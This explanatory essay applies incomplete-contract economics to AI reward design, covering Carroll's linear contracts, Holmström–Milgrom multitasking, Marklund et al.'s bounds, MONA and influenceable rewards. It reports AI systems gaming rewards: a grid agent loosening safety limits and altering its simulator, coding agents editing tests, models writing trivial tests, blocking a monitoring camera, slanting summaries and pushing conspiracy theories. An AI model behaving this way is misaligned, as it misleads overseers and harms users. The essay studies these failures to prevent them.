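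The builder might notice the flaw first. Pointing it out would lose the builder 20 in the later negotiation and save only the discount of 5, so the builder is better off by 15 if nobody mentions it.

### When only one side has thought of something

Tirole's owner suspects that the plan may have a flaw, but other economists have used the formal models of unawareness described earlier to study agents who have no such suspicion. In these models, a contract affects what people know as well as what they do, because reading a clause about a possibility makes the reader aware of it.

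Emel Filiz-Ozbay (2012) considers an insurer who knows of risks that a customer has never thought of. She shows that the insurer may deliberately leave some of these risks out of the policy, and that competition between insurers tends to make customers more aware of them. If one insurer doesn't mention that a power cut can spoil a café's stock, a rival can win the café's business by offering to cover that loss.

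Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden and Xiaojian Zhao (2012) apply the idea to employment. Suppose a cook works with ordinary care and has never considered working any other way. This is worth 80 to the café owner, who pays a wage of 30 and keeps 50. More care would be worth 100. But if the owner offers a bonus for extra care, the cook will realise that care is a choice, and that cutting corners is possible too. Because the owner can't observe care directly, the bonus then has to be large enough to make careful work the cook's best option. If it adds 25 to the cook's pay, the owner keeps 100 − 30 − 25 = 45, which is less than the 50 from saying nothing. If it adds only 15, the owner keeps 55 and should offer the bonus.

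A gap in a contract is therefore weak evidence that nobody foresaw the event, because one side may have foreseen it and had a reason to keep quiet. The von Thadden and Zhao argument also depends on the cook never discovering the alternative independently. If the cook does learn how to cut corners, an owner who relies on the cook's habits has no protection.

Kym Pram and Burkhard Schipper (2025) studied the opposite task, getting people to share what they have thought of. In their procedure, participants report how much they value the options, and the organiser then tells everyone every possibility that anyone has raised. The participants revise their reports, and the process repeats until nothing new comes up. The organiser picks the option with the highest total value and charges people for the loss their reports impose on others. Pram and Schipper show that honest reporting is in people's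 interest if what an option is worth to one person doesn't depend on what others know about it. The organiser can start out less aware than the participants, but the procedure only pools what they already know, so it can't reveal a hazard that none of them has thought of.

### Sharing the output

An owner can also look for terms that work reasonably well whatever the cook comes up with. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but not all, and has no probabilities for the rest. The principal sees only the output and can't pay the agent less than zero. She judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could give her, allowing for any other actions the agent might have.

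Suppose the owner knows one way for the cook to work, which produces 100 on average and costs the cook 25 in effort. The owner offers the cook a share α of the output. Working in the known way would give the cook 100α − 25, after allowing for the effort. The cook will choose another way only if it is at least as good, and no way of working has a cost below zero. The cook's average pay must therefore be at least 100α − 25, whatever the cook does. Since the owner keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit the cook gets,

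owner's average profit ≥ (1 − α)/α × (100α − 25) = 125 − 100α − 25/α

This is highest when α is one half, which guarantees the owner 25. In general, if the known action produces E on average and costs c, the best share is √(c/E) and the guarantee is (√E − √c)². If the owner knows several actions, she bases the share on the one with the highest guarantee.

| Cook's share | Owner's profit if the cook works in the known way | Owner's guaranteed profit |
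|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 23.3 |
| 80% | 20 | 13.8 |

An owner who was sure that the cook had no other options would offer 25%, which just covers the effort. But the cook would gain nothing from working, and might as well do something effortless that produces nothing. With a share of one half, the worst case is that the cook finds an effortless method that produces 50 on average. The cook gets 25, the same as the known method gives after subtracting the effort, and the owner also gets 25.

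Other contracts can give guarantees too, but Carroll proves that none gives a better one than the best linear contract, which pays a fixed share of output. Suppose the owner instead pays the cook a bonus of 50 whenever output reaches 50, and the known way of working produces either 50 or 150, with equal chance. On average the cook gets the same as with a half share. But the cook may find an effortless method that produces 50 slightly more than half the time and otherwise nothing. The cook prefers this method, and it leaves the owner with no profit because the bonus uses up all the output from each success.

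The general proof compares any contract with a straight-line contract. For a given contract, the owner's guarantee comes from an inequality relating her profit to the cook's pay. Carroll replaces the contract with one that turns this inequality into an equality. The new contract is a straight line and pays the cook at least as much as the old one at every level of output. The cook's minimum payoff is therefore no lower, so the owner's guarantee is no lower either. If the new contract includes a fixed payment on top of the share, the owner can drop it and save money without changing what the cook does.

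The result holds only if the unknown actions are varied enough. If the cook could only make small changes to the known way of working, a more complicated contract might be better. The result also depends on the minimum payment, because a cook with enough money could buy the right to all the output for 100 − 25 = 75, giving the owner a sure profit of 75. No contract guarantees a profit if the cook might gain a lot from harmful actions, such as taking all the food home.

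A fixed share is the best single contract, but Kambhampati (2022) proves in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that the principal can do better by choosing between linear contracts at random. Suppose the owner tosses a coin to decide whether the cook's share will be 40% or 60%, and tells the cook the result. The worst effortless method for a share of 60% produces 58.3 on average and leaves the owner 23.3. If the coin gives 40% instead, the same method leaves her 35. Her average is about 29, and no other set of actions brings it lower, so the coin raises her guarantee from 25 to that amount. The coin helps only if the cook's options don't depend on how it lands.

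Of these approaches, Carroll's requires the least knowledge of what the agent might do, but the owner still has to be able to measure everything she cares about. The guaranteed 25 is measured output minus pay. If the cook's effortless method also makes customers ill, and measured output doesn't include the later harm to the café, the owner could lose far more than 25.

### When only some of the work can be measured

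Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. A reward for the measured tasks makes the agent work harder on them, but it can draw effort away from the others. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time teaching creative thinking.

Suppose the cook works eight hours a day however the owner pays, and the day's work is worth the hours spent cooking multiplied by the hours spent checking eggs and cleaning. On a flat wage, the cook doesn't mind how the time is divided and follows the owner's request for four hours of each, which is worth 4 × 4 = 16. With a bonus for each omelette, the cook spends seven hours cooking and one on the rest. The café sells more omelettes, but the day's work is worth only 7 × 1 = 7.

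Holmström and Milgrom show that offering no bonus can be best, even for a task that is easy to measure. This helps explain why many employers pay a fixed wage. It also suggests why adding measures may not solve the problem in a large world. If the owner rewards the number of eggs checked, the cook has a reason to neglect cleaning. If the owner rewards cleaning too, the cook may neglect something the owner never thought of as part of the job.

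The argument depends on the tasks competing for the cook's time or attention. If careful checking also made cooking faster, a bonus for omelettes would encourage both. An employer can also divide the work, paying one person a bonus for the tasks that are easy to measure and another a fixed wage for the rest.

Holmström and Milgrom also connect these incentives to ownership. Suppose a café pays its driver for each delivery. If the café owns the van, the driver has a reason to drive it hard and skip the maintenance, because the wear won't show in the number of deliveries. If the driver owns the van, the driver bears any loss in its value, including losses from damage that nobody thought to mention in the contract. The café can then offer strong incentives for deliveries without having to measure how the driver treats the van.

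## What can the designer of an AI system do about outcomes nobody has imagined?

Designing rewards to train an AI system is something like writing a contract. The reward function, which gives a number to each action in each state, takes the place of the payment terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the two and show that reward functions have gaps for many of the same reasons contracts do. Designers can't think of every circumstance, and thinking of more takes time and money. They can't use a reward that no known learning method can handle, much as the parties to a contract can't use a term that no court can check. They may also leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it when they know more.

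Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game, using points as the reward. The program scored highly by circling a group of targets and never finished the race. Points had been a reasonable measure of good racing in the situations the designers had thought about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrong rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. They think designers should look for the best imperfect reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

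### What carries over from contracts

The economists' advice about work that is hard to measure also applies to AI systems. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but it is hard to reward the car for letting other drivers merge. A strong reward for speed may reduce this cooperation, just as a bonus for omelettes leads a cook to spend less effort checking eggs. The car may drive better overall if the reward for speed is weaker.

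The argument for ownership applies less well to AI systems. When nobody can list the outcomes, economists often recommend giving ownership of an asset to the party whose decisions most affect its value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the equivalent for an AI system is a broader reward. A system that labels photographs on a social network might also earn reward for the size of the network and its advertising revenue, and lose reward for bad publicity. When Google's software gave photographs of Black people a racist label, the mistake probably hurt the company on all of these measures. A broad reward could have penalised the mistake even if no designer had foreseen it.

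Ownership protects against unforeseen harms better than a broad reward does. A driver who owns a van loses money when it wears out, even if nobody foresaw that kind of wear. A program is penalized only for what its reward function measures, so a broad reward discourages an unforeseen harm only if the harm affects one of the measured quantities soon enough to influence training.

Another difference is that human agents have interests of their own to bargain over, while a program's goals come from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict still arises as soon as the program pursues a reward that differs from what the designer wants. They also discuss, more speculatively, a system capable enough to predict that its designer will rewrite its reward. Such a system might withhold information to keep the reward it has.

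Oversight can also have the hidden drawback of leaving the agent less informed. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed in 1997 that employees have less reason to learn about their work if their boss has both the right and the knowledge to overrule them. If this applies to capable AI systems, a designer may have to choose between a well-informed overseer and a well-informed agent.

### The terms nobody writes down

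Suppose you hire someone to carry boxes across a room and pay them for each box. If someone later puts a vase in the way, the worker will walk around it, even though avoiding vases isn't in the contract. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries will knock the vase over.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that law and custom fill the gap in the worker's contract. The worker expects that breaking the vase would mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. They conjecture that any robust way to make AI systems do what people want will need systems that can consult outside sources such as law and custom. But they think writing a community's norms into the system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. What to do about the vase depends on the situation. The boxes might contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those patients.

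This idea suits a large world, because people can apply a custom to things that nobody had in mind when the custom developed. "Don't break other people's belongings" covers objects that don't exist yet. But customs grow out of past cases, so they give less guidance about a kind of harm that has never happened. A system may also state a custom without following it. Most language models could probably tell you to avoid the vase, but training one to move boxes might still teach it to knock the vase over.

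### How much would a designer have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information a designer would have to give a very capable agent to make it safe. In their model, an outcome is an entire course of events, and the designer's true reward for it lies between −1 and 1. The true reward is too complicated to write down, so the designer provides information about it, such as choices between pairs of outcomes. The agent uses this information to form a proxy for the true reward. It then learns how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

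The designer fixes the proxy reward before the agent learns about the environment, and the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reaches it. Marklund and colleagues call such a reward consequentialist.

Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two benchmarks. The first is an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a robot with random settings. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is an extremely capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. It might rearrange the world to increase that reward, and they focus on cases where the result is much worse than a robot lying on the floor. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two benchmarks, so a catastrophe is always worse than what the first agent would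 do.

Their first result is a lower bound:

information needed ≥ D / p

Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. To find it, take the best chance a capable agent would have of producing one particular outcome, average this over the possible environments, and use the figure for the most attainable outcome. D depends on the gap between the safety threshold V and a number w, which is the average result of the capable but aimless agent plus half its standard deviation:

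D = V × log₂(V / w) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V) / (1 − w))

If V is 0.5 and w is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer has to provide at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two given outcomes provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million choices. If p is one in a billion, it would take at least 2.3 billion.

The small value of p matters so much because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose a café owner leaves the cook a ranked list of dishes, and the cook makes the first one for which the market has the ingredients. If each dish is possible on one day in 20, the cook will go about 20 places down the list on average. The owner therefore needs to put a good dish in every place the cook might reach, not only at the top. Marklund and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove a simple case. They sort the outcomes at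 random into 1/p groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer can't tell which, so the proxy reward must contain an average of D bits of information about each group.

Their main example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The designer rewards it for few outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. This increases both parts of the reward, but also the risk of a disastrous blackout. An agent that took random actions would be unlikely to get even one change accepted. The designer could rule out this trick after noticing it, but couldn't list every such trick beforehand.

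### How far the result reaches

The first bound assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. For example, ruling out a blackout on Monday would not indicate that a blackout on Tuesday is also bad. Nobody's wishes are independent in this way, and Marklund and colleagues treat the assumption as a limitation.

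A second bound relaxes the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. It groups outcomes into classes that the agent knows. All outcomes in a class have the same reward, but the rewards of different classes are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a class instead of a single outcome. Reaching a class could be much easier, which would make the bound much smaller.

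Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound need not shrink. They consider an environment without randomness, where the outcomes in a class are either all attainable or all unattainable. The chance of reaching the class is then the same as the chance of reaching any one of its members, so the bound doesn't shrink at all.

The bound can be far lower if whether one outcome is attainable is independent of whether the others are. Suppose each class contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, and the bound in the example above falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, but a capable agent can probably find some way to reach a class as broad as "the lights stay on" in almost any environment.

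The model also assumes that the agent already knows where one class ends and another begins, which is often the hard part. The designer of the grid software described a broad class, "few outages", and the agent found an outcome in that class that the designer would have rejected. So the second bound doesn't show that safe rewards always need an impossible amount of information, though they could be hard to write even if the bound were small.

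Marklund and colleagues also suggest that, for the coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes of information, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure seems too high. A complete record of years of computer activity might take terabytes, but the designer only has to pick out some safe outcome, not describe it in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about ten bits, however long its full description is. The total could still be very large, but only if each outcome is very unlikely to be attainable.

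The bounds apply to a designer who specifies everything at the start, which is what Savage meant by "look before you leap". Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers should keep updating the reward as they see what the agent does, and that the agent should ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. This approach can prevent one only if the correction comes before the harm.

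Their other suggestion is to limit the agent. They prove that, however little information a designer can provide, some proxy reward makes the agent do better than an untrained one, as long as something keeps it close enough to its harmless starting behaviour. The proof assumes only that some of the best untrained policies sometimes turn out better than others. Developers already do something similar when they keep a system close to its original model during training, or stop training early. But the proof doesn't show how strong the limit should be, and a designer who loosens it gradually may see results improve until shortly before they become much worse.

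### Does a small-world theory keep AI in small worlds?

Naudé (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* that using expected utility theory restricts AI systems to narrow applications, which are small worlds. He suggests that concerns about alignment (whether a system does what people intend) may then be somewhat less urgent, and that "safety issues" may be a better name for the problems that remain.

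The first step of this argument is mistaken because people can use a theory even where its use isn't justified. Binmore argues that Bayesian decision theory loses its justification in a large world, but a designer can still build a system that maximises expected reward and release it there. Similarly, an investor can follow Markowitz's formula without knowing the true averages, and lose money by doing so.

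The second step is also doubtful, because unintended behaviour occurs in small worlds too. The boat-racing game had fixed rules and controls, but its designers didn't foresee the circling. Naudé was writing about the narrow systems of early 2023. By 2026, Marklund and colleagues could cite reports of coding agents that, to score better on benchmarks, had modified the tests meant to check their work. Software is a much more open setting than a racing game, since an agent that can edit files may also be able to edit the files that measure its success.

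Naudé's view does fit systems whose designers can examine every state. If a machine can only sort eggs into two trays, its designer can check everything it might do. But the machine is safe because its actions are limited, not because it uses expected utility.

### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

The agent in the grid example was dangerous because it could work out a plan its designer hadn't thought of, and because the reward made that plan worthwhile. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, try to remove the second condition with a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

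Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. "MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" divides it into two kinds. Single-step reward hacking is a single bad action that earns a high reward, such as giving users a flattering but false answer. Multi-step reward hacking involves two or more actions that earn a high reward only in combination, such as disabling a camera and then cheating. MONA is meant to prevent the multi-step kind.

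In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest

reward now + expected sum of later rewards

With MONA, it favours the action with the highest

reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is a forecast of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what follows. It resembles the step-by-step rewards described earlier, but the agent maximises only the total approval for the current step. The agent can still carry out a long plan if the overseer recognises each step as useful, but training gives it no credit for a plan whose merits only the agent can see.

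This would also remove the loops that generous trainers created in the maze and dog experiments, because an agent gains from stepping back and forth between praised squares only if it adds up future praise.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a result about incentives using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that the action is trained to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these chains run through every later state to the last reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. With MONA, the present action isn't trained to maximise later rewards, so the chains end at the present reward and the present approval.

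The agent still has an incentive to control those two. It could gain by making a bad step look useful to the overseer, but not by acting now to make the overseer easier to fool next week. The theorem also covers only the incentives that this training creates, and a system might already have habits or goals from earlier training that lead it to plan ahead.

### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on programming problems. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote a program to be checked against them.

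A separate, fixed copy of the model scored the tests for whether they were valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the tests it passed, and this had ten times the weight of the score for the tests. The program also lost 0.002 for every character of code. The researchers used 649 problems for training and another 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

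Both training methods used the same scores. They differed in what counted towards the writing of the tests. Suppose the program would pass 70% of a varied set of tests, or all of a set that repeats one easy test ten times. Leaving out the penalty for length, the scores would be:

| Tests | Score for tests | Later score for program | Credit for tests, ordinary training | Credit for tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
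| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training therefore favours the repeated test, while MONA is indifferent between the two.

After about 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote better programs than at the start, though the ordinary one already tended to write narrower tests. By about 500 steps, the ordinary version usually wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned whatever list it received. That program was also eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which reduced its penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary version settled on programs that always returned the same answer.

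The version trained with MONA improved steadily and simply sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, it earned less measured reward than the ordinary version but did better on good tests it had not written, so a designer who looked only at the measured reward would have chosen the worse system.

But MONA's scoring did not favour varied tests, since ten copies of one correct test could also get full marks. The variety probably came from Gemini's existing habits, which MONA did not discourage. A system with worse habits might not have done so well.

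The overall result was the same in two other environments. In one, a model assessed loan applications, and in the other, a simple agent could block the camera that monitored its work. In the camera environment, Farquhar and colleagues also started with an agent that always cheated. MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it took to train a new agent, so MONA doesn't work only by keeping an agent from discovering a trick.

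They also describe an environment they left out of the main results, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents never settled on it, so MONA had nothing to prevent. The programming and loan tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed every environment to contain a trick they already had in mind. This let them measure the trick, but such experiments can't show how well MONA works against one that nobody has imagined.

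### Poor forecasts and observed results

An overseer's forecasts will often be wrong. In the camera environment, Farquhar and colleagues took forecasts from an agent that did the job properly, then added random errors. As the errors grew, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the job less reliably. Letting it look several steps ahead compensated for this, but when it looked too far ahead, it began to block the camera. Even when the errors were large, the agent worked well without blocking the camera if the number of steps it looked ahead was within a middle range.

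To find that range, a designer would need to know roughly how many steps cheating takes. Farquhar and colleagues could measure this because they had built the environment, but they say that in practice a designer would have to make a cautious guess. They also found that giving no approval prevented cheating better than giving very inaccurate approval, although without approval the agent had to look further ahead to learn the job.

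If the overseer's forecasts are replaced with observed results, any plan that leads to a good score earns approval, including one the overseer would have rejected. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment, where the model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the summary. They replaced the overseer's judgement of the summary with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model decide. The model soon learned to slant its summaries so that nationality influenced the copy's decision.

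Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways an overseer can decide whether to approve an AI agent's step by how little they depend on results. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive way is to estimate how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, and they expect this often to be the right choice. An overseer could also consult better forecasters, such as traders in a prediction market, but traders who noticed a trick might correctly predict a high score without warning anyone that it was undeserved. Simulating the results loses most of the safety benefit, and waiting for the real results amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

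This conflicts with the case for hindsight feedback, in which judges gave better ratings after seeing a simulated result. The two methods guard against different mistakes. When someone asks which fridge to buy, a single answer may sound better than it is, and seeing the result helps. When an agent works on a long task and can affect what the judge will see, it may have shaped the result to mislead the judge. For future systems much more capable than people, Farquhar and colleagues prefer forecasts, combined with other ways of catching single bad steps.

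### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues think such tricks are often easier to detect than multi-step ones, provided that each step is small enough for the overseer to judge. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a very capable system.

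The method also loses good strategies that the overseer can't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be very good. An overseer who had to approve each move beforehand would probably have given it a low rating. But a system trained with MONA can outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the return an expert would expect after each action, the system will earn at least as much of the original reward as the expert.

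The researchers who proposed MONA did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They thought it might become necessary once important kinds of reward hacking could no longer be detected or corrected, and that it would be useful sooner where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. In such cases they warned against using ordinary training with an unreliable monitor, which they compared to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, because the behaviour that survives is whatever the monitor can't detect.

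MONA helps with only some of the outcomes nobody has imagined. It removes the reward for seeking out routes that the overseer can't see, without requiring the overseer to list them. But an agent can also cause unforeseen harm by accident. If an overseer who has never heard of salmonella approves of serving soft eggs because customers like them, the agent will serve soft eggs. The quality of the agent's plans also depends on how well the overseer can forecast, and players of the beer game couldn't foresee the effects of their own orders a few weeks ahead.

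### When wishes change, and when designers retrain

The methods so far assume that what people want stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose wishes change, partly because of what an AI system does.

In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he dislikes them and rates being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a believer, and he rates each one after that at 100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, its best policy over more than two steps is always to show him conspiracy theories, because it loses 100 only once and gains 100 at every later step.

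Judging everything by Bob's original wishes doesn't solve the problem, because if he is already a believer when training starts, the system will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of serving someone whose wishes change. Each one either risks encouraging influence that the person wouldn't want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

They find that making a system short-sighted only partly helps. A system that looks one step ahead won't convert Bob to conspiracy theories, because the first step has a reward of −100. But if he already believes them, it will keep showing him more, because each one brings an immediate reward of 100.

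Short-sighted training can also fail if the designer chooses between versions by their long-term results. Suppose a company trains 20 short-sighted versions of a system, which differ slightly by chance. One of them shows Bob conspiracy theories. Over ten days it scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by his ratings, more than any version that leaves him alone. If the company keeps this version and trains the next 20 from it, the habit will spread. None of the versions planned ahead, but the company selected one that behaved as if it had. Natural selection can similarly give creatures that don't plan ahead tastes that serve them in the long term.

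A designer who relies on short-sighted training has to be careful about which figures they use to choose between versions of the system. Choosing by monthly customer numbers or yearly revenue can bring back the incentive that the training removed. But ignoring long-term results would mean missing harms that take months to appear. One compromise is to monitor these figures for signs that something has gone wrong, but not use them to choose a version.

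### Trusting advice in a large world

People who take advice from AI systems face a related problem, which is deciding how much to trust them. Researchers usually say that trust should be calibrated, meaning that users should trust a system as much as it deserves. Suppose an assistant grades eggs for a café, a wrong grade costs the café $2, and checking an egg by hand costs 20 cents. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, relying on it costs 10 cents an egg on average, so the owner should trust it. If it is wrong 15% of the time, relying on it costs 30 cents, so the owner should check by hand.

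Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this approach suits small worlds and that researchers often misapply it to large ones. It requires three things:

- There must be a correct answer that someone can eventually find out, or nobody can say how reliable the system is.
- The standard for judging the system must stay the same, but advice can change what the user wants, as it did with Bob.
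- The goals and options must already be settled, so that the only question left is whether to accept the advice.

In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in the path as a storm approaches. An AI system recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the system about which path was shorter, but length was only one part of the decision. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience.

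Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which a system could help someone make a decision. It could choose between the options, help the person decide how to choose, or help them work out what their goals and options are. Calibrated trust covers only whether to let the system choose between the options. Benk and Sokol recommend that designers put more effort into the other two levels, so that people and systems can look for sources of uncertainty together. They argue for this approach but don't test whether it leads to better decisions.

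Benk and Sokol consider the objection that researchers only need a more precise definition of appropriate trust. One existing proposal uses statistical decision theory to calculate how much a person should rely on a system. They reply that this proposal assumes known utilities and a known best answer, so it works only after someone has settled what the decision is about. They also admit that judging a decision by how someone made it is difficult in practice. Most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success, however good the reasoning.

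Past performance can still justify some trust in a large world, as it can justify a statistician's prior. If an assistant has given good advice on 200 similar purchases, the owner has reason to listen to it about the next one, even though nobody can list everything that might go wrong. That record is less helpful when the owner asks what they have failed to consider. If the assistant mentions salmonella, an owner who has never heard of it can look it up. But the owner can't tell from the assistant's answer what it left out, and may never find out unless something goes wrong.
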